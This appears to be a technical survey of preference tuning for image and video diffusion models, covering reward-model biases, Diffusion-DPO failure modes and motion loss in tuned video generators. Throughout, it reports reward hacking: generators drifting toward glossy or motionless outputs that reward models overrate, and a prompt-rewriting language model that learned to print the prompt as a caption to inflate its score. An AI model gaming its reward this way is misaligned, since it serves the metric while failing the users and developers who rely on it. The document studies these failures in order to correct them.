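CLIP scores images for unusual prompts more accurately, so many developers add its similarity score to the reward. *E-GRPO* (2026) does so to avoid oversaturated pictures, following several earlier projects. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding the CLIP score to Flow-GRPO's reward raised GenEval from 0.517 to 0.636 and style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133, while the HPS score fell only from 0.367 to 0.343.

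DanceGRPO recovered less. Its GenEval score rose from 0.522 to 0.581, but style coverage fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108, and so did CLIP similarity, from 0.293 to 0.286. It is odd that CLIP similarity fell once training started to reward it. In *Fine-Grained GRPO*, what appears to be the same combination ended with a CLIP similarity of 0.389, just above the base model's 0.388. The poor result may therefore be due more to one training run than to the remedy.

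CLIP has a bias of its own. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, describe its score as roughly

(information shared by image and text) / √( information in text × information in image ).

Suppose a prompt contains 10 units of information and an image shows all of them, plus another 10 units of detail that the prompt didn't mention. The score is 10 / √(10 × 20), or 0.71. With 30 extra units, it falls to 0.50, though the picture fits the prompt just as well. The formula is only an approximation, but training behaved as it predicts. When Ba and colleagues tuned a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on CLIP alone, its aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18. Combining CLIP with HPS-v2.1 can partly cancel CLIP's bias toward sparse pictures and HPS-v2.1's bias toward lavish ones, but only if developers find the right weights.

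Neither score reliably detects deformed objects. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with a defect such as an extra limb, and HPS scored the clean image higher in only 108. A vision-language model given an instruction they wrote picked the clean image in 161. Adding this check to the HPS reward raised Janus-Pro's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

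More recent projects use a separate score for each goal. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines preference models, one of them trained on about 5 million votes, with a score for including requested content and another for leaving out unwanted content. The method also penalizes any reward hacking the team has already observed.

### Shifting the prompt inside the reward model

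Chen and colleagues proposed their own repair, called D²-Align. It builds on the observation that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers the scores of glossy images. Instead of choosing a word, they learn a list of numbers b that shifts the reward model's representation of every prompt. If e is the representation of the original prompt, they compute

e₊ = e + b and e₋ = e − b, each scaled to length 1,

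ẽ = e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋).

The new reward is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and ẽ. Without the scaling, ẽ would equal e + 2b, so the method is much like adding the same hidden phrase to every prompt.

In the first stage of training, which lasts 3,000 steps, the team keeps FLUX fixed and adjusts b to raise the new reward of the pictures FLUX makes. In the second, they keep b fixed and train FLUX on the new reward for 20 steps. The first stage moves each prompt's representation toward pictures that the base model already makes, without explicitly targeting gloss. The correction may therefore work partly by keeping FLUX near its starting point, much as a KL penalty would.

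The table compares this method with SRPO, another competing method trained for 20 steps. It also shows the results of adding the finished correction to DanceGRPO without changing any other setting.

| Method | Reward | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | CLIP | Style coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.315 | 0.179 |
| D²-Align | HPS-v2.1 | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.323 | 0.253 |
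| D²-Align | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.314 | 0.660 | 0.328 | 0.247 |
| SRPO | HPS-v2.1 | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.302 | 0.234 |
| SRPO | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.310 | 0.659 | 0.309 | 0.198 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS-v2.1 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.293 | 0.130 |
| DanceGRPO with correction | HPS-v2.1 | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.311 | 0.205 |

D²-Align scored just below the base model on GenEval and well above it on style coverage. Twenty evaluators compared images from five models for 100 prompts and chose D²-Align's as the best overall 48.2% of the time, against 20% expected by chance.

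D²-Align has only a small advantage on composition. Flow-GRPO with CLIP in the reward reached the same HPS and GenEval scores as D²-Align trained on HPS-v2.1 alone, 0.343 and 0.636. With CLIP added, D²-Align's GenEval score was only 0.001 higher than SRPO's. The D²-Align researchers also designed DivGenBench and trained all the rival models, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

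The DanceGRPO runs are the fairest test of the correction because they differed in nothing else. With the correction, the HPS score rose by 0.009 instead of 0.051, and GenEval fell by 0.022 instead of 0.141. Both changes shrank to about a sixth, so stopping DanceGRPO early might have protected composition just as well. Style coverage is better evidence for the method because it rose above the base model's score, which less training would be unlikely to achieve.

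### Rewarding variety directly

A model trained on a less biased reward can still produce much the same picture each time it gets a given prompt. In Zhang and Liu's test of Stable Diffusion 3.5, variety fell by 33% among all images and by 29% among correct ones, so making fewer bad pictures probably explains little of the drop.

DRIFT, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, changes training in three ways:

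- It generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on the half that lie closest together. This removes outliers whose extreme rewards would pull the model sharply toward one kind of picture.
- It adds random noise to the representation of the prompt, mostly in the early denoising steps that determine layout.
- It gives each image a bonus for differing from the others in its group, up to a limit, so that the model doesn't earn a large bonus for strange or broken pictures.

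Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the bonus doesn't change which model is optimal, but their own derivation casts doubt on this. Over a full denoising run, the bonus reduces to a reward for the variety of the finished image. Suppose one picture has a reward of 1.0 and a bonus of 0.2, and another has 0.9 and 0.4. The first has the higher reward, but adding the bonus puts the second ahead, 1.3 to 1.2. The method probably works because the bonus changes which model is optimal.

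The team tested DRIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, not on FLUX. The results below are for the 3.5 model trained on PickScore. DreamSim and CLIP diversity each use a neural network to measure how different the images are. The reward is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 | 0.213 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.74 |
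| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.74 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.124 | 0.91 |

Measured by DreamSim, DRIFT restored only about a third of the variety that ordinary GRPO removed. The training bonus was also computed with DreamSim, so CLIP diversity is a more independent test, and by that measure DRIFT restored a little under a quarter. The reward also rose, which shows that variety and reward don't always trade off. But DRIFT doesn't change how the reward model scores images, so if that model is biased toward glossy pictures, DRIFT may only produce a wider range of them.

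### Asking for variety in the prompt

In *T-DIG* (October 2026), Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues tried to restore variety without changing the image model. A user enters a prompt and says what should vary, such as dog breeds or artistic style. A language model then writes several versions of the prompt that differ in that respect, and the image model generates one image from each.

The researchers trained the language model with GRPO, rewarding it for how much the pictures varied in the requested respect and penalizing it for ignoring the original prompt, writing too much or lowering the HPSv3 score. The HPSv3 penalty applies only when a picture scores below the image model's usual average, so the language model earns no extra reward for making pictures glossier than usual. Without the HPSv3 penalty, it learned to get the original prompt printed in the picture as a caption, which raised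 the prompt-following score.

Across four image models, T-DIG made the pictures about 2.3 times as varied in the requested respect, and agreement with the original prompt fell by less than 2% on average. In FLUX.2 klein, a newer and faster FLUX model, the variety score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, though agreement with the prompt fell by 5%. Much of the benefit came without training, since an ordinary language model with the same instructions raised the score to 0.28.

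All four models ended between 0.35 and 0.40, and those that varied least under ordinary prompts gained most. Their weights never changed, so they must still have been able to produce this variety, which suggests that it is usually suppressed rather than erased. Khanuja and colleagues didn't compare models before and after preference tuning, however, so this isn't direct evidence about its effects. FLUX.2 klein also went through distillation, which makes generators faster but reduces variety too.

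T-DIG also recovers a different kind of variety from the kind tuning may have removed. A base model might draw several breeds when the prompt says only "a dog". T-DIG gets several breeds by naming them in the prompt, which works as long as the model can still draw each one. Changing the prompt often didn't change the camera angle or framing. Either tuning had erased that variety, or the models never had much control over angle and framing.

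The FLUX models that Chen and colleagues tuned may be harder to repair this way. DivGenBench's prompts already name the style, tone or kind of face, as T-DIG's rewritten prompts do, yet the tuned models still produced much the same image. This suggests that tuning did more than change a default that a specific prompt can override, but it doesn't prove that the styles are gone from the weights. Running T-DIG on FLUX before and after HPS training would show how much prompts can still recover, and moving the weights partway back to the base model could help show whether the rest was erased.

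## Stable Diffusion XL trained on fixed pairs of images

During reinforcement learning, FLUX kept generating new pictures and was rewarded for whatever HPS-v2.1 scored highly, even when the score was wrong. DPO has no reward model to exploit, because the generator learns from pairs of pictures that people compared before training began. Much of the research on this approach uses Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which Stability AI released in 2023, or the older and smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5. The measured declines in SDXL's ability are small. But DPO's loss function has a flaw that can ruin a model, and the pictures in the pairs may not be good enough to learn from.

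### From probabilities to denoising errors

The DPO loss uses the probability of each output. For a diffusion model, that probability depends on every path from noise that could have led to the image, and there are too many paths to compute. Wallace and colleagues avoided this computation in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO, which compares single denoising steps.

As in Flow-GRPO, each step is a draw from a bell curve, so it is more probable the closer the network's prediction comes to it. Training therefore adds noise to both pictures in a pair, has the network predict the noise, and measures the squared error. Write e(A) for the tuned model's error on the preferred picture and e₀(A) for the base model's, and likewise for the rejected picture B. The loss is

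−log σ( −β [ (e(A) − e₀(A)) − (e(B) − e₀(B)) ] ).

This is the DPO loss with each log-probability replaced by a negative error. The replacement is approximate, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*. It uses an upper bound on the loss for the whole denoising path, and it adds noise to finished images instead of following the paths the model would take.

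The usual training data is Pick-a-Pic v2, which has about 851,000 pairs for 59,000 prompts once ties are removed. Its images came from a test version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), Diffusion-DPO worked about as well on SDXL when an AI, rather than people, compared the images.

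People prefer the tuned pictures. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, showed 20 participants six pictures for each of 55 prompts, one from SDXL and five from tuned versions, and let them choose up to three. They chose the SDXL picture 18.9% of the time and the Diffusion-DPO picture 29.5% of the time.

### How a model can get worse at both pictures

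The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. Suppose the error starts at 0.10 on both pictures and rises to 0.12 on the preferred one and 0.20 on the rejected one. The term in square brackets goes from 0 to 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08. With β = 10, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the model is now worse at denoising both pictures. If the error had instead dropped to 0.09 on the preferred picture and stayed at 0.10 on the rejected one, the loss would have fallen only to 0.64.

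It is easier to widen the gap between the two errors by raising the error on the rejected picture than by lowering it on the preferred one, because an error can grow without limit but can't fall below zero. This also makes the model worse at denoising the preferred picture, because the same weights denoise both pictures, which usually have a lot in common.

*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when training Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gap widened as intended, but both errors rose. With longer training, the pictures became oversaturated and distorted, and the preference scores levelled off or fell.

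### Limiting the push away from the rejected picture

Their safeguard weakens the part of each update that comes from the rejected picture. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two errors, the directions in which each error rises fastest. Diffusion-DPO moves the model along −(g_A − g_B), and the safeguard changes this to −(g_A − λ g_B). For a small step, the error on the preferred picture doesn't rise as long as

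λ ≤ ‖g_A‖² / (g_A · g_B).

If the dot product is zero or negative, the two goals don't conflict and λ stays at 1. Suppose g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (2, 1). The ordinary step is (1, 1), which raises the error on the preferred picture. The limit on λ is 1/2, which changes the step to (0, 0.5). This step leaves that error unchanged and still raises the error on the other picture.

Computing these gradients for all the weights made training 72% slower, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients of the network's output, which take almost no extra computation. They then lower λ further to allow for the approximation. The formula's guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to the version they recommend, though the two versions scored almost the same on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

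The table gives their results for SDXL and for FLUX.1-dev, which they trained on 186,000 pairs of their own. They tested the two models on different prompts.

| Version | PickScore | HPS-v2 | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.229 | 0.290 | 6.13 | 0.385 | 0.90 | – |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 0.229 | 0.293 | 6.14 | 0.384 | 1.02 | – |
| SDXL, with safeguard | 0.231 | 0.294 | 6.13 | 0.388 | 1.03 | – |
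| FLUX | 0.225 | 0.289 | 6.07 | 0.350 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| FLUX, Diffusion-DPO | 0.200 | 0.247 | 5.29 | 0.257 | −0.78 | 0.23 |
| FLUX, Diffusion-DPO, 1% of the learning rate | 0.225 | 0.288 | 6.07 | 0.350 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| FLUX, with safeguard | 0.231 | 0.299 | 6.19 | 0.357 | 1.11 | 0.71 |

On SDXL, there was hardly any damage for the safeguard to prevent. On FLUX, ordinary Diffusion-DPO severely damaged the model, while training with the safeguard raised every score. But the team tried only two learning rates without the safeguard, one far too high and the other so low that the model barely changed. A rate in between might have worked reasonably well.

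Much of the benefit comes from training the model less strongly away from the rejected pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a constant λ gave about two-thirds of the improvement that an adaptive λ did. On FLUX, λ was typically about 0.1, so the model learned mostly by imitating the preferred pictures.

### Other measures of distance

KL divergence depends on the direction in which it's measured, and some researchers have tried to improve DPO by reversing that direction or using a different divergence. Li and colleagues argue that Diffusion-DPO in effect minimizes the divergence from the ideal distribution to the model. That direction heavily penalizes a model for missing anything the ideal would produce, so the model spreads its output too widely. They minimize the reverse divergence instead, which favors concentrating on the most preferred kind of picture.

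On SDXL, their method raised ImageReward to 1.02 on one set of prompts, compared with 0.96 for Diffusion-DPO. When Fu and colleagues wrote their own version of it, the two methods tied. Concentrating on one kind of picture may also reduce variety, which these scores don't measure.

In *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024) changed a different part of the objective, the penalty for moving away from the base model. They tested seven penalties on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SPO, a relative of DPO that uses an extra model to judge each denoising step. With the usual KL penalty, the average similarity between images rose from 0.805 before tuning to 0.845, meaning less variety. The penalty that preserved the most variety still gave 0.837, and it had the lowest ImageReward of the seven. They recommend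 Jensen–Shannon divergence as the best compromise, but its similarity was also 0.845. The choice of penalty seems to matter little for this kind of variety.

### Steering the base model while it draws

Jiang and colleagues leave the base model's weights alone and use a tuned copy only for guidance. At each denoising step, both networks predict the noise, and the sampler uses

base prediction + w × (tuned prediction − base prediction).

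Setting w = 0 gives the base model, and w = 1 gives the tuned one. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between them. If the base model predicts 0.50 for one pixel and the tuned model predicts 0.52, then w = 5 gives 0.60. Image generators use the same method, called classifier-free guidance, to strengthen the effect of a prompt. Because w can be large, the tuned model needs only light training, which gives it less time to overfit.

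A second version trains one copy of the base model to imitate preferred pictures and another to imitate rejected ones, then adds w times the difference between their predictions to the base model's prediction. This avoids DPO's fault because neither copy learns by making its predictions worse.

The table shows how often each method's picture scored higher than SDXL's on 424 prompts, and how often participants chose it in the test with six pictures.

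| Method | PickScore | HPS-v2 | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 71.7% | 77.6% | 53.3% | 61.6% | 65.8% | 29.5% |
| Guidance from a DPO copy | 78.8% | 79.0% | 51.9% | 63.7% | 69.3% | 45.5% |
| Guidance from two copies | 80.0% | 80.2% | 50.9% | 64.9% | 69.8% | 33.0% |

The automatic scores slightly favored two copies, but people clearly favored one. The researchers suggest that participants who could choose several pictures were drawn to the most distinctive style. The automatic scores also depend on the test setup. On another set of 400 prompts, Diffusion-DPO beat SDXL on PickScore 67% of the time in this study but 48% in Fu and colleagues' test, which used stronger prompt guidance.

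### Reward, distance from the base model and variety

Jiang and colleagues also measured whether the higher rewards came with less variety and more drift from the base model. They generated 40 pictures for each of 25 prompts and measured variety as the average distance between CLIP embeddings. They measured drift with Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of 2,048 visual features in two sets of pictures. FID usually compares generated pictures with real ones, but here the reference set came from SDXL, so a low value means that the tuned model's pictures still closely resemble the base model's, not that they are good.

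Both kinds of guidance offered better trade-offs than Diffusion-DPO, with higher reward, lower FID and more variety at the same time. The team shows this only as curves, and 1,000 pictures is a small sample for FID, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size. As w grew, guidance moved the pictures further from SDXL's and made them look less natural, and past a certain point they became chaotic.

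The team trained copies for 300, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. For all of them, reward generally rose until the guidance strength w reached about 6 and then fell, but it fell less for copies trained for fewer steps. A user can lower w at any time, which isn't possible with an ordinary tuned model.

Guidance slows generation, which takes about twice as long with one copy and three times as long with two. With two copies, guiding only the first 10 of 50 steps reduces this to 1.4 times as long, but the PickScore win rate falls from 79% to 70%.

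Developers can also build the guidance into a single model by moving SDXL's weights six times as far as the light training did. This model beat SDXL 76.9% of the time, averaged over six scores, compared with 66.3% for Diffusion-DPO. Moving the weights of Gemma 3 12B, a language model, just twice as far as its tuning did had ruined it, probably because Gemma had been through full instruction tuning, while the light training had barely moved SDXL's weights.

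### When the preferred picture isn't good enough

A comparison shows only which of two pictures is better, so the preferred one may still be bad. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Preference Labels Fall Short* that many preferred pictures in Pick-a-Pic have visible defects or unnatural color.

This should matter more for better models, and most of the evidence supports that. When Fu and colleagues trained models only to imitate the preferred pictures, ImageReward rose from −0.05 to 0.66 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but fell from 0.90 to 0.85 for SDXL. But Li and colleagues found a slight rise for SDXL in the same kind of test. Chen and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO raised the PickScore of the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 22.42 to 22.70 but lowered its technical quality, measured by DeQA, from 4.09 to 3.96, although the same data had raised the technical quality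 of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Chen and colleagues used professional photographs as the preferred pictures. To make each rejected picture, they had a weak image model redraw the most prominent part of the photograph, which usually introduced flaws, so no one had to compare pictures. They first trained the generator to favor photographs over its own pictures, then applied DPO to 512 pairs of photographs and redrawn versions. After this training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 22.80 on PickScore and 4.26 on DeQA, better than Diffusion-DPO on both. In a test with 18 people, most preferred its pictures to the base model's on 11 of 15 anime prompts, so the benefit wasn't limited to realistic pictures.

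However, their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest that the pictures don't have to be real. The last three rows use the same two-stage training with different preferred pictures. The team used the most popular images from Civitai, a website where people share AI-generated images.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | DeQA | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
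| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 3.78 | 5.59 |
| Two stages, photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| Two stages, Pick-a-Pic | 21.26 | 0.67 | 3.68 | 5.86 |
| Two stages, Civitai | 21.57 | 0.74 | 4.01 | 5.96 |

The popular generated images worked better than photographs as the preferred pictures on every measure. The results seem to depend on how good those pictures are, and photographs are one reliable source of good ones. Pick-a-Pic's pictures raised the preference scores but not technical quality, as we'd expect if people had chosen appealing pictures with defects.

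More training data can help even when some of it comes from weaker image sources. Jiang and colleagues applied DPO to SDXL using a newer dataset and, separately, a subset of it limited to better image sources. The full dataset gave slightly higher scores.

### Whether fixed pairs cost less than reinforcement learning

Diffusion-DPO did little measurable harm to SDXL, whereas reinforcement learning cut FLUX's GenEval score from about two-thirds to half. But the base models differ, and Diffusion-DPO also produced smaller gains. None of these studies trained the same model with both methods until people liked the results equally, then compared how much ability each version had lost.

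The closest available comparison on SDXL involves SPO, which falls between the two approaches because it trains on images the model generates during training. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, SPO beat SDXL on PickScore 89% of the time, compared with 72% for Diffusion-DPO. But on CLIP, which measures how well an image fits the prompt, SPO beat SDXL only 33% of the time, compared with 62% for Diffusion-DPO. This is consistent with the idea that training on fixed pairs reduces ability less partly because it changes the model less.

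Results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium show the opposite on technical quality. Flow-GRPO with PickScore as its reward and no KL penalty raised PickScore by 1.22 and DeQA by 0.09. On the same test prompts, Diffusion-DPO raised PickScore by only 0.28 and lowered DeQA by 0.13. However, the Flow-GRPO model's main loss was in variety, which this comparison does not include.

Training settings can also matter more than the choice of method. On FLUX, Diffusion-DPO lowered the GenEval score by 0.43 at one learning rate, about three times the drop from reinforcement learning. At a learning rate 100 times lower, it did not lower the score.

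## Video models that move less after preference tuning

Video generators make many of their visible mistakes when something moves. Limbs bend the wrong way and objects vanish between frames, while a nearly still scene often looks fine. Preference tuning can therefore make clips look cleaner by reducing motion. Several teams have measured this loss of motion, and some have corrected it.

### Why people choose the calmer clip

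Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, trace the loss to how developers collect comparisons. Developers usually generate two clips for the same prompt from different starting noise, so the clips differ in layout and amount of movement. One may be clean but almost static, while the other shows the requested action but has a distorted arm or some flickering. Annotators tend to choose the clean one. DPO then makes similar clips more likely, and the model learns to avoid faults by reducing movement. Wu and colleagues call this motion bias.

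The instructions given to annotators may have contributed. They listed prompt match, visual quality and consistency over time as criteria, but not the amount of movement, and a frozen clip is perfectly consistent. Annotators who followed them carefully could still have favored calm clips. With FLUX, HPS-v2.1 gave high scores to glossy pictures that people would mark down, whereas here the training data accurately recorded what people chose.

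### Better clips with less motion

The team used their own text-to-video model to generate two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts. Two annotators judged each pair, and a reviewer corrected errors. Removing ties left about 10,000 pairs. The team then trained the model with the DPO loss for diffusion models, adapted to flow models.

They tested the result on prompts that call for action, 128 with difficult motion from VideoJAM-bench and 419 from MotionBench, which the team compiled. The dynamic degree, the percentage of clips that contain substantial motion, comes from VBench, a widely used set of automatic tests. The other scores below are for VideoJAM-bench and come from VisionReward, a reward model trained on human judgments of videos.

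| Version | Dynamic degree, VideoJAM-bench | Dynamic degree, MotionBench | Visual quality | Text alignment | Consistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 84.16 | 83.69 | 0.192 | 0.770 | 0.354 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.25 | 72.55 | 0.371 | 0.867 | 0.636 |
| Matched pairs | 84.69 | 79.95 | 0.341 | 0.843 | 0.602 |
| Matched pairs, labeled by second | 85.38 | 84.73 | 0.376 | 0.863 | 0.632 |

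Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the visual quality score and improved text alignment and consistency, but it cut dynamic degree by 11 points on MotionBench and 4 on VideoJAM-bench. The 4-point drop probably understates the loss, because VBench counts each clip as either moving or not, so a clip can slow down a lot without changing the count. VisionReward's separate motion score fell by about a fifth on VideoJAM-bench, from 0.680 to 0.535.

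These prompts ask for action, so a clip without it doesn't do what the user asked. In one example, the prompt described a dancer making sharp, isolated movements. The pretrained model deformed the dancer's limbs. DPO fixed the limbs but left the dancer almost still. Yet the text alignment score rose on this benchmark, so it seems to be a poor measure of whether the requested action takes place.

### Two clips from the same real video

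To remove the bias, Wu and colleagues made both clips in a pair move in the same way. They took a real video x that fit the prompt and mixed it with two different samples of noise, n₁ and n₂:

(1 − η) · x + η · n₁ and (1 − η) · x + η · n₂.

The model then removed the noise from each mixture. For example, with η = 0.75 and 40 denoising steps, a mixture is a quarter real video and three-quarters noise, and the model runs only the last 30 steps. The early steps determine the overall motion, so when they are skipped, both clips keep the real video's movement. The clips still differ in details such as hands and faces, which annotators can compare.

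The team chose η at random between 0.65 and 0.8 for each pair and used the same value for both clips. When they tried different values within a pair, the clip that kept more of the real video usually won. Training on these pairs quickly reached a low loss but didn't improve the model's videos. They suspect the model learned to recognize traces of η instead of quality.

Matched pairs alone recovered all of the lost motion on VideoJAM-bench and two-thirds of it on MotionBench. But visual quality and text alignment improved less than with ordinary DPO.

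One likely reason is that matched pairs are less varied, so the model has less to learn from. Wu and colleagues also point to the DPO loss. Suppose two clips share the same background, copied almost exactly from the real video, and one has a deformed hand. The model's denoising error on the background might be 0.10 in the good clip and 0.12 in the bad one, because the deformed hand disturbs its predictions elsewhere in the frame. DPO pushes the first error down and the second up. The push grows with the size of the error, so the upward push is slightly stronger, and the model gets worse at drawing a background that had nothing wrong with it.

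The team tested part of this explanation on 5,195 photographs, blurring a patch that covered about 6% of each. FLUX's error outside the patch was higher for the blurred versions and grew as the blur got stronger. This supports the explanation, though the test used still images and a different model.

### A label for every second

The ideal fix would be to ignore every part of the picture that the two clips share. As an easier approximation, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to compare the clips one second at a time. The loss then adds up a term for each second, based on that second's label, and leaves out any second that the annotators called a tie.

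In more than 60% of pairs, each clip was preferred for at least one second. A single label for the whole clip would have taught the model to imitate the winner's bad seconds too. Labeling each second also left more pairs usable, since more than 80% had at least one usable second but only about a third had a usable label for the whole clip. Labeling 10,000 pairs this way took about as long as labeling 30,000 pairs as whole clips.

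The resulting method, DenseDPO, matched ordinary DPO on quality and text alignment and kept slightly more motion than the pretrained model had. To test whether the improvement came only from annotators judging short clips more accurately, the team combined the labels for each pair into one by majority vote and trained on that. The results were about the same as for matched pairs with ordinary labels, so the improvement came from training on each second of video separately.

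An AI judge also does better with shorter clips. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the human choice on 53% of whole clips, little better than chance, but on 71% when it judged each second separately and those judgments were combined by vote. Training on o3's labels for individual seconds gave nearly the same motion and visual quality as training on human labels, but used 5.5 times as many videos.

### Reward models and frozen clips

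Many developers use a reward model instead of annotators, and it can inherit the annotators' bias. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 generated clips and made a frozen copy of each by repeating a single frame. The reward model VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher about 70% of the time, while another, VideoReward, did so only 18% to 20% of the time. VisionReward learned how much to weight each aspect of a video from people's choices, which tended to go against moving objects. VideoReward averages its scores for each aspect.

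A reward model can pass this test and still lead a video model to generate less motion. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an open video model with scores from VideoAlign, the project that produced VideoReward, and the model's videos lost almost all their motion.

Their model was Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters. For each prompt it generated eight clips and, as in GRPO, the reward r for a clip was its score relative to the group average. The team then added fresh noise n to each finished clip x₀ and trained the network on

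r · ‖v − (n − x₀)‖²,

where v is the velocity that the network predicts. This is the ordinary training loss for a flow model, multiplied by the reward. The method can include a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, but the standard video runs left it out.

The researchers compared three rewards. The first used VideoAlign's scores for text alignment, motion quality and visual quality. The second replaced the visual quality score with one from HPSv3, the preference model for images. The third added a reward for the amount of motion.

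| Training reward | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model, no guidance) | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign, with HPSv3 for visual quality | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| The same, plus a motion reward | 75.00 | 84.13 |

The team made one clip for each of the 72 prompts VBench uses to measure dynamic degree. Training on VideoAlign reduced the number of moving clips from 39 to 2. The motion quality score didn't prevent this, probably because it rates how good the movement looks, and little can look wrong in a clip that barely moves. VideoReward's success with frozen copies doesn't offer much protection either, because training compares clips that all move to some extent and can amplify even a slight preference for the calmer ones.

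Other work has found similar problems. In *Diffusion-DRF*, a January 2026 paper, training on VideoAlign initially improved the overall score on a newer version of VBench, but the score then gradually declined. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an editing model on a combined reward reduced motion by 61%, though the clips matched their prompts better. Optimizing the clips' latent representations for the same reward reduced motion by 55%. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the 55% drop, since this kind of optimization normally leaves the model's weights unchanged.

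### Paying for motion directly

Choi and colleagues' motion reward uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. For each of eight pairs of neighboring frames, a program averages the speed of the fastest 5% of pixels, divides it by a threshold that depends on the resolution, and limits the result to 1. The reward is the average over the eight pairs. At the resolution used for Wan, the threshold is 11.25 pixels per frame, so if the fastest pixels average 9 pixels per frame in every pair, the reward is 0.8. Speed above the threshold doesn't increase the reward.

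This reward raised dynamic degree to 75.00, well above the pretrained model's score. However, VBench also measures dynamic degree with optical flow, so the team had trained the model on something close to the test. The result shows that training can restore motion when the reward favors more of it, but is weaker evidence that the motion looks right. *SHIFT* (2026) also uses optical flow, together with tracked points, to counter the loss of motion in models that animate a still picture.

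The comparison with the pretrained model depends on whether that model uses classifier-free guidance. Choi and colleagues sampled the tuned model without guidance, and their main baseline was the pretrained model without it. Guidance raises the pretrained model's dynamic degree, which measures motion, to 65.28 and its overall score to 83.10. Compared with the guided model, the tuned model scored 10 points higher on dynamic degree but only 1 point higher overall. It scored lower on VBench's semantic score, which measures how well clips match their prompts (76.28, down from 80.64). The largest drop was in the score for drawing the requested colors, from 91.40 to 75.94.

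### How the overall score hid the loss

When the reward included HPSv3, the number of moving clips fell by nine-tenths, while the model's overall score rose by more than 4 points. Selecting a version by that score would therefore have favored the nearly motionless one.

The arithmetic of VBench makes this possible. Its overall score is 80% quality and 20% semantic score. Quality is a weighted average of seven measures, in which dynamic degree counts half as much as each of the others. Its share of the overall score is therefore

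0.8 × 0.5 / 6.5 = 0.062, or about 6%.

The fall in dynamic degree from 54.17 to 5.56 lowered the overall score by only 3 points, and gains on other measures more than made up for it. Stillness may have produced some of those gains, because a frozen clip does extremely well on four of the seven quality measures, which reward a steady subject, a steady background, a lack of flicker and smooth motion. Those four make up about half of the overall score.

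By the same arithmetic, the motion reward's increase in dynamic degree from 5.56 to 75.00 should have raised the overall score by 4.3 points. The score rose by only 3.7, so the other measures together must have lowered it by about half a point.

Two tuned models can have similar overall scores but differ greatly in how much their videos move. *FewStepRL* (2026) reports two methods whose overall scores differ by 0.32 points and whose dynamic degree differs by 5.56, which is enough to account for the whole gap in overall score. Choi and colleagues trained SkyReels, a model that animates a given picture, with three methods and the same mix of rewards, including one for motion. The overall scores were all between 86.2 and 86.6, but dynamic degree was 47.56, 51.22 and 72.36. The pretrained model's dynamic degree was 64.63 without guidance, so two of the three methods reduced motion despite the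 motion reward.

### VideoDPO and McSc

In an earlier method, too, including motion in the reward didn't reliably preserve it. *VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) built preference pairs without annotators. The model generated four clips for each of 10,000 prompts. A program scored them on picture quality, steadiness, amount of motion and match with the prompt, then paired the best clip with the worst. Training gave extra weight to pairs with unusual scores, which tended to have the clearest differences.

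Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *McSc*, later tried to correct the bias on one of the same models, VideoCrafter2.

| Model | Training | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | None | 42.50 | 80.44 |
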